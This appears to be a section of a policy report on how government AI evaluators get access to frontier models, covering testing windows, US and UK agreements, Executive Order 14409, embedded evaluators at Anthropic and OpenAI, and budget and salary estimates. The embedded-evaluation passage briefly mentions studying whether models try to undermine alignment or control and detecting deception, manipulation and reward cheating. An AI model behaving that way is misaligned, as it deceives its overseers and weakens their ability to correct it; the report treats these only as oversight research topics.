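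### How much time evaluators get

The best-known standard for how long evaluators should have access comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had far less time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

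With one to three weeks of access, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. They seldom have time to build new tests, adapt the scaffold or repeat runs that went wrong. An evaluator with one week instead of four also has to process tokens four times as fast to finish the same test.

Better access can make up for some of the time lost to a short testing period. Token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, and a company's own test results can show where problems are likely. But evaluators need time to read what they receive, and a thousand pages of internal documents delivered four days before a report is due will be of little use.

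A longer testing window can delay the release and make the results less accurate, because the developer may still be changing the model. After four weeks, the evaluator may have a thorough report on a version that nobody will use. One remedy is to start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, and that the outside tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

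### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It says that working closely with companies also gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and a chance to support their safety decisions. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic let both AISI and CAISSI, then called CAISI, test several versions of their safeguards. The companies also shared details of how the safeguards were built, known weaknesses, content policies and classifier scores for particular prompts.

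This access goes well beyond what a customer gets, and Charnock and colleagues consider it the current state of the art. They place it in the middle of their three levels of access, a level that also includes fine-tuning and token probabilities. On this evidence, the two governments have had better access to safeguards than the phrase "voluntary testing" might suggest. AISI had only a few days with Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the developers were less generous with time.

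By May 2026, the American center had agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, and the other three joined that month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two earlier agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Edwards reported that the May agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit directions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan. Policy changes can therefore alter the terms of access without a change in the law.

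The center's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough each one was. It could include both a short benchmark run on a public model and a month of work on an unreleased one.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, created another route to early access in the United States. It ordered a classified cyber benchmark, and a model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other national security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

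The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, asked for 90 days. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 business days, which is similar to the European standard, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one a minimum. A company could therefore offer the US government three days and still comply with the order.

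A further practical difficulty is that the government needs some access before the 30 days begin, because somebody has to run the benchmark on a model before the NSA can say whether the order covers it. Under the order, developers are expected to consult the government about whether a model under development qualifies. A voluntary framework with rules for these consultations was due by August 1.

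The White House has kept that framework private. On August 4, it reviewed the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The government finalized it in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

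There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they leaked, developers could train models on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Those reasons don't justify withholding how many days evaluators get or whether they may test a version without safeguards, and outsiders need such details to judge whether the reviews are credible. Tech Policy Press proposed keeping the classified tests while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review.

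The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It adds that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A June 2026 letter from Senator Budd's office notes that the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

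The secrecy affects other governments too. Conner listed as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that much of its work focuses on, even if it has good relations with the companies. Axios also couldn't establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

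The order has limits that publication wouldn't remove. A model that is unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall outside its cyber benchmark. Congressional Research Service analysts saw a risk of gaps if important developers decline to take part, the definition is narrow or the review is too short. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also explicitly leaves open models alone once developers have released them.

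Observers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer safely refuse. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July.

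The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI described the government's request publicly, and Forlini also reported the action against Anthropic. These events are good evidence that the government can influence when a company releases a model, but weaker evidence about testing. A company worried about export controls has a reason to give evaluators access, but the public record of these cases doesn't show how much time evaluators got or which versions they could use.

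### The EU's power to demand a model

The European AI Office can back its requests for access under Article 92 of the AI Act with fines, so it doesn't have to rely on pressure of this sort. On paper, its powers go well beyond black-box access, because it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline.

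The formal requests that the Office sent on August 24, 2026 were requests for information, which can produce documents and test results but not a model to run. The Office makes these requests under a different power from its power to demand access, so they don't show that it has used the access power. Demanding access would also be harder than requesting information, because the Office would have to specify the access it wanted and have people ready to use it.

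Alongside this power, the Code of Practice covers what companies should provide to the outside evaluators they engage. Signatories promise "appropriate" access, but the code is vague about what that means. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring, at a minimum, black-box access before release for at least 20 business days, with helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought and classifiers that the evaluator can turn off, though they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. If their reading is right, a signatory that gives an evaluator one week for a major new model will usually fall short.

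### Why companies set limits

Companies have a serious reason to fear theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Shallower access also carries risks. A helpful-only version would help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack, and researchers have used token probabilities to infer details of a closed model's internal design. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government that collects such material also becomes a target.

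Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do most of this work without taking anything away. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled interface or in a room on the company's premises. Accounts can expire after an agreed period, and logs can record what each person opened. These controls address the risk of copied weights fairly well but do less about what people remember. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

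Logs can also show the company what the evaluator asked, but technical methods may eventually protect both sides. In March 2026, NIST's AI center began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the evaluator's private tests can be run on the company's private model. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at large scale. For a model due for release within a month, evaluators will probably have to rely on contracts, supervised rooms and trust.

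Trade secrets are a concern even when theft is unlikely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company won't publish for commercial reasons. Nondisclosure agreements are the usual solution, and they work well when the evaluator needs the secret only to reach a conclusion, but less well when the secret is the main evidence for it, because readers then have to trust the evaluator.

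The companies' last objection is that longer tests can delay a release, and that the engineers who would set up special access usually have other urgent work. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every test from scratch, and having one person at the company coordinate each test. These measures would reduce the paperwork, but a company would still lose money while a finished model went unreleased, and under a voluntary system the company decides how much of that loss to accept.

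### Private evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried bringing evaluators onto their premises as another way to give access without publishing secrets. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started.

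Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, described the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

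This last right partly solves the problem with nondisclosure agreements. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they can find out that some is missing and whether the evaluator objected.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that cover particular subjects for fixed periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They will look at training, evaluation and internal use, with "scoped rules of access." Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation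 and cheating for reward.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged this program much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators. He also thought OpenAI was plausibly meeting its separate commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

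The narrower terms have some advantages. Apollo knows in advance which four questions it will investigate, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Six people with a general right to look around might find less if they had no clear plan. But a fixed scope mainly covers questions that somebody thought to ask beforehand, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face tend to begin where nobody was looking. An evaluator with broad access can follow up a worrying remark heard over lunch.

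SE Gyges (2026) rejects even the broader arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. METR has disclosed the social ties. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which include a right to publish without a veto. That right answers part of the criticism, but not the point about withdrawal. Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss the authority those examiners represent, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

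These arrangements show that a leading developer can let outsiders see its internal systems and keep operating, which weakens any claim that security makes such access impossible. However, the access belongs to the private evaluators. AISI or its American counterpart can read what METR publishes, but that doesn't give either of them the right to check it against the original evidence.

### What the bills in Congress would change

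Several proposals would move American law toward giving government evaluators the standing that METR lacks. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

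Three later proposals deal more directly with dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None had become law by December 4. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would reverse the present bargaining position, because a developer that refused a test could expect to wait for approval, and the delay would hurt the developer more than the evaluator.

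The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it comes closest to making Anthropic's arrangement with METR a legal duty, and it would let public employees observe training and internal use, which tests of a finished model can't show. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators would probably arrive in the second half of 2028. Until then, American access would still depend on agreements and government pressure.

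## Staff and total budget: published estimates against what evaluators have

The draft SAFE AI Act would make AI companies admit government evaluators, but the government would first have to hire them. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave CAISSI at most $10 million. Tokens alone could cost an ambitious testing program nearly twice that, and staff cost far more than tokens. Two American think tanks have estimated the total cost. Both want the government to spend more on CAISSI, which is a good reason to check how they got their numbers.

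### How the $84 million estimate adds up

In May 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the annual cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" center, at $26 million, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" center, at $84 million, would do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI to prepare the country for advanced AI.

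IFP's calculation uses a salary of $195,200 for every employee, which was the top Washington rate in 2025 for GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to get the full cost of employing someone, because NIST's internal operations cost about 1.78 times what it spends on salaries. The result is about $351,000 per employee.

IFP then divides the center's work into four parts and gives a cost for each. Dividing each cost by $351,000 gives almost exactly a whole number of people, which suggests that the estimate began as a list of teams.

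| Work | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The center also needs managers and support staff. IFP allows roughly one for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 more people if the ratio applies to all 148. It adds 10% to staff costs for other overhead. On top of that subtotal, it adds 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for compute. The whole calculation is:

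total = number of staff × $351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

This comes to about $456,000 per person. At that rate, 163 to 173 staff would cost $74 million to $79 million, somewhat less than the published $84 million. The center would need about 184 staff, including 36 managers and support staff, to reach that figure.

IFP's cost per person looks realistic. AISI spends £66 million a year and has about 200 staff. At the exchange rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, that is $89 million, or about $443,000 per person, which is close to IFP's figure. The comparison is less exact than this suggests, because AISI's budget may also pay for research grants and may not include all of its compute. IFP's figure could also be slightly high. If the 1.8 multiplier already includes general overhead, the extra 10% counts some overhead twice, and removing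 that 10% would lower the estimate by about $8 million.

The number of staff is much harder to check than the cost of each one. IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organizations and compared the teams in its estimate with those at bodies such as AISI. It doesn't derive the 70 test developers from a list of tests and the time each would take to build. It says research on detecting backdoors could use many more people, but that it kept the number down because others can do much of this work outside government. $84 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of a center of AISI's size, but it doesn't show that a center needs to be that size.

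Some of the money would also pay for things other than testing. The two parts of the work that include developing and running tests account for 74% of the $52 million. Adding a proportionate share of the other costs brings them to about $62 million, which also covers writing standards and following AI progress abroad. The rest of the budget would pay for activities such as hackathons and international standards meetings, which a government that only wanted credible tests could cut.

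However, some costs would fall on other agencies. IFP expects the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security to help develop tests involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and CAISSI's budget would not include the cost of all their specialists. As a rough guide to the amounts, the Biden administration's budget request for 2025 sought $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess how people might misuse AI, in addition to $50 million for what is now CAISSI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*.

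### Whether the compute budget is large enough

Compute for the equipped center, at 8% of staff and overhead costs, comes to $5.0 million to $5.7 million a year. If the same percentages apply to the limited center, it would have about 57 staff and $1.8 million for compute.

In the worked example in the compute section, testing one model in four areas of risk cost about $145,000 in tokens. Thorough elicitation, which adds trial runs to improve the scaffold and prompts, raised that to $870,000. The equipped center could therefore afford to test 39 models without the trial runs, but only six or seven with them. For the limited center, the figures are 12 and two.

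Testing 20 models a year with thorough elicitation would cost about $17 million in tokens, raising the equipped center's total from $84 million to about $95 million. The worked example probably overstates the cost of biology tests, but it leaves out rented chips and test environments, which the same compute budget would have to cover. An evaluator could save money by giving only the most capable models its largest token budgets. Then $5 million to $6 million could support useful work, though it would leave little room for unexpected releases or much longer tasks.

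Setting the compute budget as a percentage of staff costs is a bigger weakness than the figure itself, because the number of tokens an agent needs has no fixed relation to the number of people employed to test it. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, the maximum token bill rose 20-fold without any change in staff. A budget set this way will fall behind whenever token limits rise like this again.

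### Why the other estimate differs

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed an expanded center, "CAISI+," in its memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The center would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo's funding figures, from mid-2025, are $67 million to $155 million a year to run the center and another $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

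FAS and IFP envisioned different centers. FAS wanted CAISI+ to fund and carry out research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, and wanted its director to be able to warn the president directly in an emergency. IFP's plan included less research but more work on standards and with industry. The largest difference is a computing facility secure enough to protect a developer's model weights from theft by another state. FAS considered this facility essential for some tests and recommended starting early because it would take a long time to build, while IFP did not include the cost of one.

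Secure computing and outside research probably also raise CAISI+'s cost per person. In FAS's staffing plan, 25% to 35% of employees work in policy and support. If everyone else counts as technical, the center would have 107 to 231 people in total. The table below applies IFP's figure of $351,000 per person to that range.

| | Smaller CAISI+ | Larger CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 80 | 150 |
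| All staff | 107–123 | 200–231 |
| Staff cost | $38–43 million | $70–81 million |
| Yearly budget | $67 million | $155 million |
| Left for everything else | $24–29 million | $74–85 million |

The equipped center in the IFP estimate has about $19 million left after staff costs. The smaller CAISI+ would have fewer employees and a lower total cost than that center, but would cost more per employee, at $545,000 to $626,000 a year compared with $456,000. The larger CAISI+ would spend about as much on facilities, compute and research as on staff.

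Setup costs make a fair comparison harder. They would add $31 million to $55 million a year if spread over five years, the length of the first authorization FAS proposed, and bring the annual total to between $98 million and $210 million. This overstates the long-run cost because a secure building should last longer than five years. FAS also suggested building in stages and starting with the Department of Energy's computers, which would let CAISSI postpone much of the expense.

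The estimates overlap between $67 million and $84 million, but this is weak evidence that the right budget is in that range. Both organizations used AISI as a reference point, so their estimates would probably have been similar even if AISI were twice or half the size it needs to be.

### Assumptions that could change the total

IFP expects that, once built, "these tests can run for many years before needing major updates," so it plans to hire many test developers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests. AISI's measurements make that lifespan look doubtful for cybersecurity tests, because by spring 2026 Mythos Preview had already leveled off near the top of one such test, The Last Ones.

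Suppose the hardest task in a new set of tests would take a skilled person ten times as long as the tasks the best models can now complete reliably. The models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete reliably, would need to double about 3.3 times before the tests became too easy. That would take just under 16 months at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, one doubling every 4.7 months, and about 27 months at the slower pace it had estimated three months earlier.

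Some of the work would last longer. Engineers can reuse the software that runs the tests, and a test for political propaganda in foreign models stays useful as models get better at programming. But hacking tasks need regular replacement, so most of the people who write them can't move to other work. The $84 million for the first year stays the same, but CAISSI would need new money if it later wanted more people to run tests, because it couldn't simply transfer the developers.

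IFP acknowledges that its single salary figure is too high for administrative jobs and too low for senior technical ones, but correcting it might barely change the total. If 30 senior researchers earned $300,000 each and the 36 managers and support staff averaged $100,000, salaries would rise by $3.1 million for the first group and fall by $3.4 million for the second. However, if federal rules prevent CAISSI from paying $300,000, it couldn't use the savings on administrators to hire those researchers.

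A larger risk is that the estimate includes too few people who aren't researchers or engineers. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement for the AI Security Institute, described an organization of about 200 people, with over 100 in technical roles. The others work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. If all 119 people in the first three parts of the IFP plan were technical, the center would have only 65 others. Matching AISI's ratio of roughly one to one would take 54 more non-technical staff and cost about $25 million a year. CAISI might not need them all, since it can draw on the rest of NIST for some support, but if it had too few, engineers could end up doing the paperwork.

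IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its evaluator received the same share of government spending as Britain's. This is a poor guide to what CAISSI needs, because testing a model for hacking ability takes the same tokens and roughly the same staff however large the country's budget. At $456,000 per person, $850 million would pay for an organization of more than 1,800 people.

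The figure also depends heavily on what counts as government spending. Britain's public spending is roughly £1.4 trillion a year, and US federal spending is a little over $7 trillion. If the US spent the same share of that total as Britain spends on AISI, it would spend between $300 million and $400 million. One can use either number to show that Britain gives this work a higher priority, but AISI's actual $89 million is the better starting point for planning.

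### What the American and British evaluators have

The next table compares the estimates with the evaluators' resources. A US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026. The staff figures for the two IFP versions come from the calculation above.

| Body or plan | Date | Money | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Fewer than about 67 | Appropriation |
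| CAISSI | Fiscal 2025–2026 | $10 million over two years | | Loan |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | | President's request |
| CAISSI | June 2026 | $20 million | | Authorization in a House bill |
| CAISSI | 2026 | $100 million | | Authorization in a draft bill |
| AISI | 2026 | £66 million ($89 million) a year | About 200, over 100 technical | Current funding |
| AISI | October 2026 | £120 million ($161 million), period not given | | Announced addition |
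| IFP, limited center | May 2026 | $26 million a year | About 57 | Estimate |
| IFP, equipped center | May 2026 | $84 million a year | About 184 | Estimate |
| FAS, CAISI+ | Mid-2025 | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million for setup | 80–150 technical | Estimate |

Published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets disagree because some count CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for technology projects, and others don't. The loan added about $5 million a year to CAISI's appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included it, putting CAISI's budget for 2026 at $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News counted only the $10 million appropriation, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

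The CAISSI staff figure in the table is inferred from Transformer's report that AISI had more than three times as many staff. If AISI had 200, CAISSI had fewer than about 67. The Associated Press has since reported departures. At $351,000 per person, the $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for compute.

Even the full $15 million is well below the $26 million estimated for a limited center. CAISI runs evaluations with that money, so the estimate can't be the minimum needed to run any tests. A center with less money can test fewer models or choose cheaper tests, and it may be hard for outsiders to tell which it has done.

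AISI has about as much money as the equipped American center would, and several further resources. Its website lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This is the value of the machines, which AISI shares with other users, not a yearly budget. The machines help with open-weight models and AISI's own research, but don't reduce its token bill for closed models. According to the job advertisement, AISI's Alignment Project has also awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams.

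Britain also sets its funding further in advance. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government's 2025 spending plans set aside £240 million for AISI. At £66 million a year, that would last just over three and a half years. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

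The Treasury did not say how many years the new money covers. If spread evenly, it would raise AISI's budget to £106 million a year over three years, or £96 million a year over four. Even the smaller increase, £30 million a year, is about $40 million, four times CAISI's current appropriation.

AISI has also moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move and the science department's breakup on July 22, but did not state a new budget for AISI.

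The European AI Office is not in the table because current figures for its testing staff and budget are not available. A total for the whole Office would be a poor substitute because it would include employees who check companies' documents for compliance with the AI Act and may never run a model.

### Proposals for more American money

CAISI may not receive the large sums named in American bills and budget requests. The president's budget request is a proposal to Congress. An authorization approves a program and often suggests how much Congress should spend on it, but the agency normally can't spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation. The request for fiscal 2025 was $50 million, but according to FAS, the center's funding in the middle of that year was $10 million.

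The 2026 appropriation also limited CAISI's funding. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement accompanying the spending agreement, which gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million without going against the statement, and at least $45 million was for other AI work.

The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus $16 million for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is almost exactly the cost of the limited center. IFP notes that the administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, so it doesn't reflect the jump in hacking ability that followed.

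Members of Congress have considered larger amounts. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorize $100 million, enough for the equipped center even with the larger token budget. The bill stalled, partly because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. Lawmakers then tried to add a similar amount to the AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill that would establish CAISSI in law. According to Transformer, they were stopped by a House rule that limited the bill's authorization to a ceiling of $20 million set by the Appropriations Committee.

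Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the narrower bill on June 25. If Congress passed it and then appropriated the full $20 million, CAISSI would have twice its current appropriation but less than the president requested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more often.

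The administration could raise CAISI's budget without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move about 70% of the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, between projects. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take nearly 10% of that flexible money. NIST would have to cut other research to do it, and the "up to $10 million" wording could also prevent the increase.

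The Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund would suit equipment or a temporary surge in testing, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff because salaries recur every year.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropies. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects, while appropriations would still fund CAISSI's core work. Keeping the two sources of funding separate would help protect CAISSI's independence from the companies it tests.

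### Funding for fiscal 2027

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for the fiscal year that began on October 1. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies on May 13. Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026) reported that the vote split along party lines after a dispute over cuts to science and economic development agencies. The bill would provide about $77.3 billion, 0.9% less than in 2026. The committee's Democrats said it includes $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programs, excluding projects that individual members requested for their districts.

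The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the same group of agencies, almost $4 billion more than the House committee approved. The two chambers still have to agree on a final amount, and a larger total for the group wouldn't guarantee more for CAISSI.

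Until they agree, agencies are operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps spending at the previous year's rate. It expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Another extension would probably leave CAISSI with about $10 million a year. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISSI has started the new fiscal year with about a third less than it had in the last one, unless some of the loan remains unspent.

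## Salary limits and slow hiring

If Congress doubled CAISI's budget, the center would still have to persuade people who could work for an AI company to take a federal job, and then get them through the hiring process. The record of the past decade suggests that slow hiring and, since 2025, insecure jobs contribute at least as much to the government's shortage of technical staff as low pay, which officials often blame. Low pay does make it harder to recruit senior researchers, but AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff with a top advertised salary almost equal to the American limit.

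### The federal pay scale and its ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees work under the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The job determines the grade, and employees move up the steps mainly through length of service. They also receive locality pay, a percentage of base pay that varies with local labor costs. In Washington, it is 33.94% in 2026, according to *Salary Table 2026-DCB* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency.

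By law, base salary and locality pay together can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. That level is $197,200 in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), up from $195,200 in 2025. A GS-15 employee in Washington reaches the ceiling at step 6, so the last five steps all pay the same. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay about $220,000. San Francisco has a higher locality rate but the same ceiling, so senior staff there reach it at a lower step.

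For less senior people, the job's pay grade matters more than the salary ceiling. A GS-13 job in Washington starts at $121,785 and a GS-14 job at $143,913.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own pay system, with career paths and broad pay bands instead of grades. The fourth band for scientists and engineers covers the equivalent of GS-13 and GS-14, and in Washington it runs from $121,785 to $187,093 for people who don't supervise others. The wide bands give managers more room to reward a strong engineer without a promotion. But the top band in NIST's 2026 pay tables stops at $197,200, the same cap as the General Schedule.

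Agencies have several ways to pay more than that or to avoid the usual hiring process.

| Route | Approximate pay limit in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientific and senior-level posts | $228,000 | OPM controls the number of posts |
| Critical-position pay | $253,000, or more with the president's approval | OPM must approve it, and the law allows 800 positions across the government |
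| Excepted service | Depends on the law behind the appointment | Often changes how an agency hires, not what it can pay |
| Assignments from universities and nonprofits | The home institution's salary | Usually two years, at most four, and closed to employees of AI companies |

IFP says CAISSI will need to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the GS-15 maximum, and suggests using senior scientific posts and the excepted service to do it. It says temporary assignments are stopgaps and wouldn't be enough even for its limited version of the center. CAISSI would need the president's approval to offer a researcher $300,000 through either senior scientific posts or critical-position pay.

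Higher salaries would also use up a small budget faster. With IFP's multiplier of 1.8, an employee earning $300,000 costs $540,000, so CAISSI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 18 such people instead of 28 at the old salary ceiling. The multiplier probably overstates the difference, since a better-paid researcher doesn't need more office space, but a special pay scale would do little for CAISSI without a larger budget.

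### AISI's talent allowance

The British civil service also has pay scales that are low by the standards of the technology industry. AISI works around them by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. According to UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is part of an employee's normal pay and employees can spend it as they like. However, AISI calculates its 28.97% pension contribution on the base salary alone.

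The 2025 figures come from UK AISI's job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, and the 2026 figures come from its July advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*.

| Level | Base salary, 2025 | Base salary, 2026 | Total pay, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £105,000–115,000 |
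| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. AISI has cut the allowance from £76,230 in 2025 to £70,395 and raised the base by the same amount. It did this at every level, so nobody's total salary went up. An employee at the top level gains about £1,700 a year in pension contributions at the current rate, but inflation has reduced the value of the £145,000 total.

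AISI also offers the allowance for jobs outside research and engineering. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists the same scale for a program manager. Both 2026 advertisements place these jobs outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists, on the grounds that the jobs require deep technical knowledge of frontier AI.

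At October's exchange rate, AISI's £145,000 limit is about $195,000, within roughly $3,000 of the American ceiling. AISI's pay is more competitive locally, because technical jobs generally pay less in London than in the United States. Still, AISI has hired far more people than CAISI under almost the same nominal limit, so the limit can't fully explain CAISI's size.

### What companies and nonprofits offer

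AI companies pay much more than either government. In 2025, the salaries Anthropic advertised for research engineers in the United States typically started at around $300,000, and some ranges went above $500,000. Those figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary. An engineer at the federal ceiling who moved to a $300,000 job would earn about 50% more.

The pay gap is smaller with independent evaluators, whose work is closer to that of CAISI and AISI. METR advertised research posts at roughly $250,000 and up in the same period, while Apollo Research, which recruits mainly in London, offered around £100,000 to £200,000. AISI can match only the lower half of Apollo's range. CAISI's pay falls further short of METR's, and METR can also offer to place its researchers inside Anthropic.

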